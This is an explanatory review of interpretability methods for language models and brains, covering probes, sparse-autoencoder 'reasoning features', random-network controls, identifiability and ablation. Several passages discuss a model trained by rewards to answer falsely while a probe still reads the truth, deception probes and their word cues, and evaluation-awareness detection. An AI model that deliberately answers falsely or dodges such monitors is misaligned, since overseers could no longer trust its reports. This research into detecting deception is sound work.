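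A correlation with reaction time makes it more plausible that the brain uses the information but does not prove it, as Grootswagers and colleagues acknowledge. A missing correlation is only weak evidence that the brain ignores the information. The people in the scanner were doing an unrelated task, the reaction times came from different people, and 15 scans per group may be too few to detect a small effect.

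Probes also leave open whether a model uses the information they detect. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a probe trained on both compliant and deceptive examples could read the truth from a model's final layer with an AUROC of 1.000, even though the model had learned from rewards to answer falsely and did so on every trial tested. The model may have computed the truth in order to avoid stating it, or it may have followed some other rule and left the truth unused. The probe's score would be the same either way, so telling the two apart requires an intervention. Some probes even succeed on untrained networks with random weights.

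## Checking whether a feature tracks a process or only its surface cues

A feature that fires mostly on step-by-step reasoning may be responding to the reasoning, or just to words such as "wait" and "therefore" that tend to come with it. Both kinds of feature have the same likelihood ratio as long as the words and the reasoning occur together, but they respond differently to text that has one without the other. A word detector will fire on a recipe that contains "therefore" and miss an argument written without the usual phrases.

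Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, developed a procedure for telling them apart. Other researchers had compared activations on chains of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer, with activations on other text, and had called the features with the largest differences "reasoning features". Ma and colleagues accept a feature as a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

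1. It activates reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text.
2. It doesn't activate on non-reasoning text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning text.
3. Its activation stays about the same when someone changes the tone, vocabulary or presentation of a passage but keeps its logic.

### Selecting the candidates

The team compared two sets of reasoning text, one from difficult mathematics problems and one from questions on many subjects, with the Pile, a large collection of general text. They sampled 1,000 texts from each source, cut them to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text. They then ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, which is nearly the same as $d'$, and kept the top 100. They did this in 22 configurations, which covered six open models and varied the layer, the dataset and, in two cases, the ranking measure.

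In the 14 main configurations, the average $d$ of the top 100 features was between 0.68 and 1.04. If activations were bell-shaped with equal spread, a response above the midpoint between the two means would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.7 to 2.3, about the same as Broca's area for language. The real activations are heavily skewed, so a higher threshold might do better, but these candidates were not very selective. The top features also depended heavily on the dataset. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features for one reasoning dataset were also in the top 100 for the other, which is surprising if the features track reasoning in general.

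### Inserting cue words

To test the second criterion, Ma and colleagues found the tokens in the reasoning text on which each candidate feature was most active. They inserted some of these tokens into 500 passages from the Pile and compared the feature's activation there with its activation on passages without insertions. Four of their eight methods inserted three single tokens, for instance at the start of the passage or in place of random words, and the other four inserted short sequences. They classified each feature by the largest increase that any method produced.

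| Class | Increase in activation ($d$) | Significance | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | $p < 0.01$ | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | $p < 0.01$ | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | $p < 0.05$ | 18% |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not significant | | 26% |

The shares are pooled over the 14 main configurations. Within each of those configurations, the first three classes together made up between 45% and 90% of the candidates, the range given in the paper's abstract. In the other eight configurations, they made up between 43% and 96%.

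Taking the best of eight methods inflates these figures very little, because with 500 passages in each group, chance would produce a $d$ of 0.2 less than once in a thousand comparisons. The bigger problem is that 0.2 is a small effect, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.56, so the inserted words explain little about how a weakly token-driven feature behaves. The effect was large for 23% to 66% of candidates in the main configurations, and for at most 8% in the older Gemma 2 models.

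Ma and colleagues give raw activations for one configuration. The average was 417 on general text, 550 on general text with a few words inserted, and 558 on reasoning text, so the insertions closed almost the whole gap. The corresponding medians were 26, 69 and 144, so the insertions closed only about a third of the gap between medians. They reproduced the features' strongest responses much better than their typical ones.

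### Searching for counterexamples

The context-dependent features might still be responding to something superficial, such as a style of writing. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of them from each configuration and had Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google, look for counterexamples:

1. Gemini receives the feature's top tokens and some passages that activate it strongly, with the activation at each token. It proposes a hypothesis about the pattern that the feature detects.
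2. It writes five non-reasoning passages that contain the pattern, and five paraphrases of strongly activating reasoning passages that keep the meaning but change the wording.
3. The researchers run all ten through the model under study. A non-reasoning passage counts as a false positive if the activation exceeds half of the feature's maximum on reasoning text. A paraphrase counts as a false negative if the activation stays below 5% of that maximum.
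4. The process repeats for up to ten rounds, and stops early once there are three valid counterexamples of each kind. Gemini then gives a final interpretation and classification.

One feature in Gemma 3 4B fires on the word "I" in the phrase "First, I need to". It fired about equally strongly whether the sentence went on to plan a calculation or to mention wiping a table. It did not fire on a calculation about marbles after Gemini rewrote it without that phrase.

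None of the 248 features examined in the main configurations passed, and Gemini classified 236 of them as confounds with high confidence. It also rejected all 126 examined in the other configurations. An appendix on the number of search rounds covers only 153 features, with no explanation for the difference from 248. The search took two rounds or fewer for three quarters of these 153 features and reached the limit of ten for three of them.

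These results are strong evidence against the claim that any of these features fires when, and only when, a passage contains reasoning. They are much weaker evidence about likelihood ratios, because a deliberate search can find three false positives as easily for a feature that fires wrongly on one ordinary passage in 10,000 as for one that fires on every cookery book. Ma and colleagues also don't report trying the search on features already known to track a concept, so it isn't clear how often such features would pass.

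Some of the counterexamples are debatable too. One passage labeled as non-reasoning describes someone working out which board goes at the bottom of a bookshelf, and another plans how to review a novel. If a feature responds to planning, these are correct detections. One paraphrase meant to preserve the reasoning only asserts that the ethical risks of AI are greatest during data collection, so it may have lost the reasoning along with the wording. Gemini both wrote these passages and judged the features, and an independent reader might have rejected some of the passages. But many other counterexamples show clear failures, such as a supposed reasoning feature that responded strongly to a description of a sculpture.

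### Why a sparse autoencoder might keep the cue

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect this result. Suppose an activation during reasoning has two parts. One is a cue of strength $a$, such as the word "wait", which always lies in the same direction because the word doesn't change. The other part varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, and its total size $b$ is spread evenly over $n$ other directions.

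The sparsity penalty, with weight $\lambda$, subtracts $\lambda/2$ from the strength in each direction and sets anything smaller than that to zero. The cue loses $\lambda/2$ once, but the varying part loses it in every direction. If $E$ is the expected squared length of the varying part that survives, the theorem states that

$$E \le b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

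For example, let $a$ and $b$ both equal 1 and let $\lambda$ be 0.2. The cue keeps a strength of 0.9. If the variation is spread over 100 directions, at most 48% of its squared length survives. The limit falls to 5% with 400 directions and to 0.3% with 900. A second theorem gives a similar result for autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the strongest features instead of using a penalty.

The theorem distinguishes stable signals from scattered ones. It shows how an autoencoder could keep the cue and lose the reasoning if the reasoning is scattered, but it doesn't establish that reasoning is scattered. If a language model had a single stable direction for noticing a contradiction, for example, the penalty would preserve that direction just as it preserves the cue. Ma and colleagues describe their mathematical model as a simplified motivation for their experiments, and it doesn't cover how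 autoencoders learn their directions in training.

### Features of reasoning text and features of reasoning

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by comparing activations. A process could be spread over many features, none of which meets the strict criteria alone, just as the difference between two units' activity can reveal pain that neither unit clearly indicates by itself. A feature could also respond partly to a cue and partly to reasoning, in which case it would fail the criteria but still carry some information about the process.

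Their labels also describe the text rather than what the model was doing. Given the same preceding text, a model computes the same activations whether it wrote a passage or is only reading it, so testing it on text it didn't write is not a problem in itself. But these passages were 64-token extracts without the original question, and the mathematics ones came from solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini, so the model under study often had no problem to solve. Predicting the next word of an ordinary passage from the Pile, on the other hand, may take some inference. The study therefore tests whether features detect reasoning text. A feature that tracks the model's own reasoning could fail this test, although someone who named a feature from similar text has no better evidence for the name.

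The comparison with general web text was also likely to favor features that track surface cues. Chains of thought differ from the Pile in their subject matter, their use of "I" and how often they announce the next step, and a feature for any of these could rank highly. Ma and colleagues were following the practice they wanted to test, so this criticism fairly applies to the practice itself. A better-matched comparison might have produced better candidate features.

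### The case for reasoning features

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed positive case in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, first released in 2025. They studied a version of the open model Llama 3.1 8B that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs to reason. They chose ten words that signal hesitation or a change of approach and appear far more often in DeepSeek-R1's outputs than in ordinary written solutions. They then used a measure called ReasonScore to pick out features that are especially active around those words, from two tokens before to three after, and that respond to many of the ten rather than just one. Of 65,536 features, they took the top 200, read examples for each, and kept 46 that seemed to express uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

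Because this method looks for features near cue words, it can't show whether a feature tracks a process or only the cue. Galichin and colleagues have two further kinds of evidence. One comes from amplifying features while the model solved problems. They report results for seven features, six of which raised the model's scores on all three tests. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, where the score rose from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more problems solved. They had chosen most of the features for doing well on one of the three tests, so the gains on that test partly result from selection. The gains on the other two are better evidence, but all six features were compared with the same baseline, and a baseline run that scored low by chance would make every feature look helpful.

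Ma and colleagues ran a small steering test, amplifying the top three features from one layer of Gemma 3 12B. None improved the model's score on either of two benchmarks. They give this little weight because steering can change performance without affecting reasoning. Amplifying a feature that detects "wait" may make the model write "wait" more often, which can prompt it to check its work. By the same logic, a lack of improvement is weak evidence that a feature has nothing to do with reasoning. In the abstract, they describe the changes as minimal, but one feature cut the score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 37.9% to 13.6%. The amplification probably disrupted the model's output in general, because this score is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

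The second kind of evidence from Galichin and colleagues is harder to explain by cue words. They trained autoencoders on different combinations of model and text and looked for the 46 features in each. None appeared when the original Llama model read ordinary text, and only 4% appeared when it read reasoning text, although that text contained all the cue words. When the reasoning model read reasoning text, 51% to 60% appeared. A simple detector for "wait" should have appeared in the original model too. However, the team counted a feature as present only if the new autoencoder had a very similar direction, and they acknowledge that training could have rotated a direction enough to hide it.

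Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, offer a different account of the same pair of models. They found a direction in the original Llama model that makes the reasoning model backtrack (abandon a line of work and try another). It has no such effect in the original model. They argue that training gave an existing representation a new use, and that token-level attributes can't trivially explain its effects.

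*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) also starts from features that promote keywords, but then ranks them by how well they control the model's strategy. Redirecting the model away from mistaken approaches raised accuracy by 7 percentage points. This is compatible with the findings of Ma and colleagues, because a feature can be useful for changing how a model reasons and still be a poor sign that it is reasoning. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) also draws this distinction.

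Neither group has established whether the 46 features themselves track reasoning or only its surface cues. Ma and colleagues tested the autoencoder that Galichin and colleagues had trained, but chose candidate features by Cohen's $d$ rather than ReasonScore.

### Designing matched controls

Researchers can check this by varying the process and its cues separately. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) used this approach to test the claim that probes can detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Test questions usually have a distinctive format, so the paper's dataset crosses two contexts (evaluation or ordinary use) with two formats. Probes trained in the usual way mostly tracked the format. Different training may fix this, since *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites a finding by Devbunova that training on pairs in which format is no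 longer correlated with context recovers a genuine signal.

The same design works for deception. The next table gives invented figures for how often each of two features fires on deceptive and honest answers. Words such as "secretly" and "pretend" appear in 80% of the deceptive answers and 5% of the honest ones.

| Answers | Word detector: deceptive, honest | Likelihood ratio | Deception feature: deceptive, honest | Likelihood ratio |
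|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76%, 8% | 9.4 | 76%, 8% | 9.5 |
| With cue words | 92%, 85% | 1.1 | 78%, 8% | 9.8 |
| Without cue words | 10%, 4% | 2.5 | 68%, 8% | 8.5 |

The two features look equally good across all answers, but the first is nearly useless once the answers are separated by wording. It could still help flag suspicious answers as long as liars keep using those words, though a text search would do the same.

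To run this test on a real feature:

1. Define the process without referring to wording. For deception, ask the model the same question in a neutral setting, and look for answers that contradict what it says there when it has a reason to mislead.
2. List the cues. Include the feature's top tokens, and the words and formatting that best separate the two groups of answers for someone who sees only the text.
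3. Fill all four groups (deceptive or honest, with or without cues), matching them for subject and length. Sample many of the model's own answers and sort them, and edit answers only when a group is too small. Ask people who can't see the activations to check that an edit hasn't changed whether the answer is deceptive.
4. When inserting cues, also insert the same number of unrelated words into other copies. A feature might respond to the disruption rather than to the cue.
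5. Choose the threshold on separate answers, then report a likelihood ratio for each cue condition along with the counts. If a feature fires on 16 of 200 honest answers in one group, its false-positive rate there could be anywhere from about 5% to 13%.

A similar control works when researchers remove features to test whether the model relies on them. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) studies multiple-choice questions, where a supposed reasoning feature might only represent the letter of the answer. It finds the features that fire on each letter alone, then repeats the removal but keeps those features, to check whether the effect depends on them.

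Matching can rule out only the cues someone has listed, so a feature that passes should still go through an open-ended search for counterexamples like the one with Gemini, preferably with people checking the passages.

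## Checking the method on systems whose answer is known

Researchers can test a method for inferring cognitive processes from activity in brains or language models by applying it to a system they already understand. If the system cannot think, any mental process the method finds is a false positive. If the system is a machine with a known design, they can compare the method's results with that design.

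### A dead salmon in the scanner

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) reported the best-known false alarm in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge what each person was feeling. Of the 8,064 voxels they searched, 16 were significantly more active during the photographs than during rest, including a cluster inside the brain cavity. Someone making a reverse inference from this result could have concluded that the salmon was thinking about the people's feelings.

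The team had counted a voxel as active if its $p$ value was below 0.001, which happens by chance about once in a thousand tests. With 8,064 tests, chance alone should produce about eight such voxels. They had also required at least three active voxels together, but this gave little protection because, like most analysts, they had smoothed the data by averaging each voxel with its neighbours, which makes false positives clump.

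They then repeated the analysis with two corrections for the number of tests. One limits the probability of getting any false positive in the whole scan (the family-wise error rate). The other limits the expected share of false positives among the voxels reported as active (the false discovery rate). Neither correction left any active voxels, even when the team relaxed both limits from 5% to 25%. If chance accounts for about eight of the 16 voxels, about half of the detections are false, which exceeds even the relaxed limit on the false discovery rate.

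Analysis software already included these corrections, but many researchers didn't use them. In the full journal article, Bennett and colleagues reported that 60% to 75% of the fMRI studies published in each of five journals in 2008 had used one. At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 had.

Correcting for multiple comparisons guards only against wrongly concluding that a region was active. Insula activity could remain statistically significant after any correction and still be poor evidence that people love their iPhones.

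### Probing a network that has learned nothing

A language model with random weights is the nearest equivalent of the dead fish. It has the same architecture as a trained model but hasn't learned anything. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a randomly initialised BERT, averaged the activations over each sentence, and looked for signs of whether the review was positive or negative. Several principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, correlated with sentiment at $p < 0.05$, and a simple probe identified the sentiment of held-out sentences more often than chance.

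Multiple testing could explain the correlations. If someone tests 100 components in each of 12 layers at the 5% threshold, about 60 will pass by chance. But multiple testing doesn't explain the probe's success on sentences that weren't in its training data. The probe probably succeeded because even a BERT with random weights gives each word its own fixed list of numbers. Sentences containing "dreadful" therefore produce different activations from sentences containing "delightful", and a probe can learn the difference. Unlike the salmon's signal, which was noise, this difference carries real information about the words in the review, so a statistical correction won't remove it. It still isn't evidence that the network has learned to judge sentiment.

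Méloux and colleagues therefore propose comparing the trained network with randomised copies of itself. Suppose a researcher trains the same kind of probe on $B$ random networks, and $k$ of them score at least as well as the trained one. The $p$ value is

$$p = \frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

The team used 20 random networks, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or about 0.048. The trained network had to beat all 20 for the result to be significant at the 0.05 level.

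With 1,000 review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was distinguishable from the random networks. The later layers did show an upward trend. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers passed the test, and the effects were much smaller than when compared with guessing. Other researchers had also found the middle layers best for grammar, so a well-supported finding can pass the test.

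The third experiment tested whether a small model, Pythia 160M, represents where places are. The team randomised the model's layers but kept its trained embeddings, the lists of numbers it assigns to tokens before the first layer. These embeddings already contained some geographical information. The final layers of the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations higher than the random ones, which is good evidence that training those layers made location easier to read. The size of the improvement is less clear, because the paper describes a change in $R^2$ (the share of variation that the probe explains) from about 0.12 to about 0.38 as a decrease.

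Failing this test doesn't show that a trained model lacks the process. The model could use the same easily read words as a random network but do something with them that the random network cannot. With only twenty random networks, the test is also coarse. If a researcher corrected for testing 12 layers by dividing the 0.05 threshold by 12, even a perfect result would need at least 239 random networks to be significant.

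The choice of control also matters. Shuffling the sentiment labels tests whether a probe succeeded by chance, and the probe on the random BERT could well pass that test. Randomising the whole network tests whether training made any difference. Keeping the embeddings and randomising the rest, as in the geography experiment, tests what the trained layers add to the embeddings.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

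In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, had Llama 3.1 70B describe them, and scored the descriptions with fuzzing, the test in which a model judges whether the right tokens are marked.

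In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. They were further apart in the smallest models. As a further control, the team gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, even if the token was repeated. The scores then fell almost to chance.

This contrast suggests that a feature can score well just by firing on a particular word. As long as each word has a consistent vector, a random network can pass that vector along in altered form, and an autoencoder can find a feature that fires on the word. The description "fires on the word *wait*" is then accurate and earns a high score. Heap and colleagues supported this explanation by measuring how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Features in the random networks tended to fire on one token or a few, while those in the trained models became less tied to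 particular tokens in later layers.

The scores therefore don't distinguish word detectors from features that require training. Heap and colleagues' measurements of token spread indicate that autoencoders find more in trained models than in random ones, and the researchers don't claim otherwise. They recommend measuring how abstract features are and routinely including random networks for comparison.

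Another control randomises parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on activations from Gemma 2 2B while keeping some of the autoencoders' parts fixed at random values or close to them. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for the quality of their descriptions, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. On a test of editing the model's knowledge, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72.

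One of the closest baselines wasn't very random, which makes these results less damning. It let each feature's direction move until its cosine similarity with its random starting point fell to 0.8. A direction within that limit can still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a real feature, enough to pick up much of it. The tests still show that a good score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

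### Neuroscience on a computer chip

Tests on random networks can reveal false positives, but they can't show whether a method finds the right answer when there is one. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with a design that engineers understand completely. They simulated all 3,510 of its switching transistors while it started up three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, which they treated as the chip's behaviours.

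To imitate brain damage, they disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game could still draw its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games, and 186 for just one. These 186 carry out small operations, such as part of an addition, that only one game needed during start-up, though a researcher who knew nothing about chips might call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

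The other methods also produced results that looked like findings about a brain.

| Method | Result | What the design shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their wiring | Several types | There is only one physical type |
| Relating activity to the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors strongly tuned to brightness | The tuned examples have no direct role in brightness |
| Averaging activity over an area | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products |
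| Predicting one area's activity from another's past (Granger causality) | In *Pitfall*, no influence from the accumulator, which holds results, on other storage | That influence exists |
| Reducing all the activity to six components | Components that follow the clock and the switch between reading and writing memory | Both signals are real, but they explain little about how the chip computes |

Some of these results were correct. For example, Granger causality also detected a real influence in the opposite direction, from the other storage to the accumulator. But a researcher who didn't have the design couldn't have told which results were correct.

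When only three games are compared, each of the 186 transistors can seem perfectly selective for one game. Jonas and Kording thought this selectivity was unlikely to hold for other games. Even if it did, it would support a predictive inference about which game was running, but not a functional inference about what each transistor does.

#### Is a chip too unlike a brain?

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some neuroscientists told him that he was attacking a straw man. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He objected that brains have spare circuits that can take over when others fail, and that they respond variably to the same situation. He also argued that learning changes a brain's wiring, while a chip runs different software on fixed hardware,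 and that evolution has made brains highly specialised, for instance at recognising an angry face.

Jonas and Kording reply that many of the differences between the chip and a brain should make the chip easier to analyse. It has fewer parts, it behaves the same way every time, and researchers can run any experiment on it. The brain's spare circuits also support their argument, because they make brain damage harder to interpret. People may still manage a task without a region that normally contributes to it.

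Sejnowski's point about specialisation is harder to answer. The games are programs stored in memory, so there is no reason to expect a transistor to be devoted to one of them. But some brain areas may be devoted to faces, and if so, a study of brain damage could correctly identify them. Jonas and Kording accept that a large mammal's brain has far more functional specialisation than the chip. Their experiment shows that studies of damage can suggest specialisation where none exists, but not how often this happens in brains.

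The scale of the damage also matters. In a parable by Brown (2014), *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She picks out those that fail only at displaying video and finds that their damage overlaps on the video card. She correctly concludes that video needs this card, but she still doesn't know how the card works. Jonas and Kording similarly allow that removing the whole graphics chip might roughly separate functions. They also think damaging transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation, such as an addition, instead of starting a whole game.

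### Recovering features that researchers planted

Researchers can build a similar test for sparse autoencoders by generating artificial activations from features they choose. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding about 20 of them in varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with 3,200 features and the right level of sparsity, and checked whether the learned directions matched the ones used to make the activations.

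When all the features were equally common, three of the four kinds explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the planted features. One of these three kinds matched 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth kind, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features per example, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

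An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features. It may also miss a feature for a rare process such as deception, so failing to find one is little evidence that the model has none. However, the planted features were random and independent of one another, and those in a real model may be easier or harder to recover.

### When different mechanisms fit the same recordings

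Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of the available kind would determine it uniquely. An explanation of a network is non-identifiable if a different, incompatible explanation passes all the same tests. More recordings of the same kind won't help us choose between them.

Suppose a small network receives two statements, A and B, and answers "yes" if exactly one is true. Someone records two units inside it.

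| True statements | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 2 | No |
| Only A | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Only B | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Both | 1 | 3 | No |

On one account, unit 1 signals "at least one is true" when it is above 0, and unit 2 signals "both are true" when it is above 2. The network outputs "yes" when only the first signal is present. On a rival account, unit 1 signals "only B" when it is above 2, and unit 2 signals "only A" when it is at 0. The network outputs "yes" when either signal is present. Both accounts fit every row, so recording the same four cases more times wouldn't distinguish between them.

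A researcher could distinguish the two accounts by setting both units to 2, because the first account then predicts "yes" and the second predicts "no". The recordings can't distinguish them, since this combination never occurs without intervention.

Interventions can leave more than one explanation, though. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network on this same task, called exclusive or (XOR). The network had two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough for them to examine every possible circuit. They also tested two candidate algorithms by swapping activity between inputs and checking whether the network's answer changed as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each at several places in the network. Many different circuits also reproduced the network's answers without error, and a single circuit could have several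 consistent interpretations.

XOR has only four possible inputs, which don't constrain an explanation much. A richer task would allow more demanding tests, but a larger network would also contain far more candidate circuits than anyone could check, so it is hard to say how common the problem is in large language models. Some of the conflicts are also milder than others, because the team counted two explanations as incompatible even if they differed only in which neurons carried out the algorithm. That difference may not matter to a psychologist who only wants to know which process is under way.

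A conclusion is justified if it follows from every explanation that fits the recordings. In the example, the network distinguishes "exactly one" from the other cases, and it answers "yes" whenever unit 1 is more active than unit 2, so anyone can predict its answer from the activity. The recordings don't justify the claim that the network first computes whether both statements are true, because the rival account explains them without that step.

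The measured effect of a fully specified intervention also remains valid. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that the effect of changing a given component under given conditions has a single correct value. That effect does not show that the mechanism resides in the component. If two pathways can each produce the answer alone, a circuit containing either one will reproduce the behaviour.

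Méloux, Portet and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. Any account that works reliably, including on new inputs, is enough for predicting or controlling a model. But claiming that the model is carrying out a particular process means choosing one account over its rivals, and that requires a test for which the accounts predict different results.

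## Testing by intervention

A recording can show that a unit is active during a process, but not that the process depends on the unit. To test that, researchers change the unit's activity and measure the effect on the system's behaviour. In people, they mostly rely on damage from strokes and injuries, but in a language model they can overwrite any activation, rerun the same text, and undo the change afterwards.

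### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation removes the activity of chosen units. In zero ablation, the researcher sets each unit to zero. In mean ablation, the researcher sets it to its average over a large body of text. If the model then does worse on a task than it does after losing the same number of random units, the chosen units matter for the task. But a unit may never be zero on ordinary text. Setting it to zero then gives later layers input unlike any in training, and this alone can lower performance.

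Activation patching reduces this problem by giving a unit the value it takes on a different input. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, use pairs such as "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table", which call for "are" and "is". If a model is run on the first sentence with one neuron set to its value from the second, and the model then leans towards "is", that neuron helps carry the subject's number to the verb. The choice of the second input matters, because patching from another plural sentence would not show whether the neuron carries number. Hu and colleagues also note that results can depend on how the model's output is measured.

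Patching neurons one at a time is slow. The smallest model that Han and colleagues studied has 1.3 million neurons of the kind they examined, so it would need 1.3 million runs for every pair of sentences. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. For neuron $i$, the score is

$$\text{score}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

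Here $z_i$ is the neuron's activation on each input, and $L$ measures how much more strongly the model predicts "are" than "is". The last term, the gradient, is the rate at which $L$ changes as the neuron's activation rises. If a neuron's activation is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and its gradient is 0.2, its score is 0.4. A neuron that responds very differently to the two words but has a gradient of zero scores zero, because the difference doesn't affect the answer.

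A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, so attribution patching can misestimate the effect of a large one. For instance, if a later unit is switched off, the gradient through it is zero, although a larger change might switch it on. Researchers therefore use attribution patching to find promising neurons, then actually patch or ablate them.

Steering adds activity to test whether it is enough to change a behaviour, whereas ablation removes activity to test whether the behaviour depends on it. The researcher picks a direction $\mathbf{d}$, such as a feature's, and changes the activations from $\mathbf{x}$ to $\mathbf{x} + \alpha\mathbf{d}$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The effect on behaviour can be indirect, as with the features that may improve reasoning just by making a model write "wait".

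None of these methods measures a likelihood ratio. If every task depends on a certain unit, removing it will impair all of them, but its activity won't indicate which task is under way. To tie a unit to one process, researchers also have to show that removing it spares other processes.

### Double dissociation

Suppose damage to region A ruins someone's arithmetic but leaves their reading intact. Region A may be specialised for arithmetic, or arithmetic may be the more fragile skill, which suffers first from any damage. Now suppose that in someone else, damage to region B ruins reading but leaves arithmetic intact. Fragility can't explain both cases, because damage bad enough to ruin the sturdier skill should have ruined the fragile one too. Neuropsychologists call this pair of results a double dissociation.

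People with damage confined to the brain's language areas provide one half of such a pair. Their language is badly impaired, but they can largely still do arithmetic, reason generally and infer what others are thinking (theory of mind), according to studies cited in *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025).

In one example, Han and colleagues asked the model Qwen2.5 32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they zeroed the 5% of neurons most important for language tasks, the answer contained grammatical errors but got the physics right. When they instead zeroed the 5% most important for physical reasoning, the answer was grammatical but got the physics wrong. The averages over many tasks are better evidence than this single example, which was chosen as an illustration.

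A double dissociation shows that two tasks depend on different parts, or on the same parts to different degrees, but not that any part is devoted to a task. In the microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied, a transistor needed only by *Donkey Kong* and another needed only by *Pitfall* would form a double dissociation, even though neither one's function is specific to games.

### Three attempts to find brain-like networks

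AlKhamissi and colleagues took their localizers from brain research. To find language units, they gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words and ranked the outputs of every layer by how much more strongly they responded to the sentences than to the non-words. They then ablated the top units in ten models and tested the models on three collections of language tasks.

Removing 164 selected units (0.125% of 131,072) from one Llama model caused a large drop in performance ($d$ = 0.8), while removing 164 random units had little effect ($d$ = 0.1). Removing a selected 1% of Mistral 7B's units left it unable to complete "The quick brown fox", and it wrote "fool" over and over. With a random 1% removed, it completed the sentence normally.

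The other two localizers gave mixed results. The first compared hard sums with easy ones to find an equivalent of the multiple demand network. In three of ten models, ablating the top 1% of units it selected impaired performance on a set of mathematics problems more than ablating random units did. The second compared ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs or other records. Ablating the units it selected had a specific effect on theory-of-mind questions in four of ten models.

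A few months later, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested these two localizers on 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. They zeroed the top 1% of units and compared the damage with that from zeroing the bottom 1% or a random 1%. On three theory-of-mind tests and three tests involving mathematics or visual reasoning, zeroing the top units did not do significantly more harm than the controls. On one mathematics test, zeroing the bottom units did the most harm. On all three theory-of-mind tests, zeroing the units from the arithmetic localizer also did more harm than zeroing those from the theory-of-mind localizer.

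Han and colleagues used attribution patching instead of a contrast to select neurons. They assembled 46 tasks in four domains, each corresponding to a network in the human brain, and built hundreds or thousands of matched pairs of questions for every task. In six models, they found the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores on one task. They then ran the model on a different task, giving these neurons the values they take on the other question in each pair. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 when they didn't.

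| Domain of the patched neurons | Tasks | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

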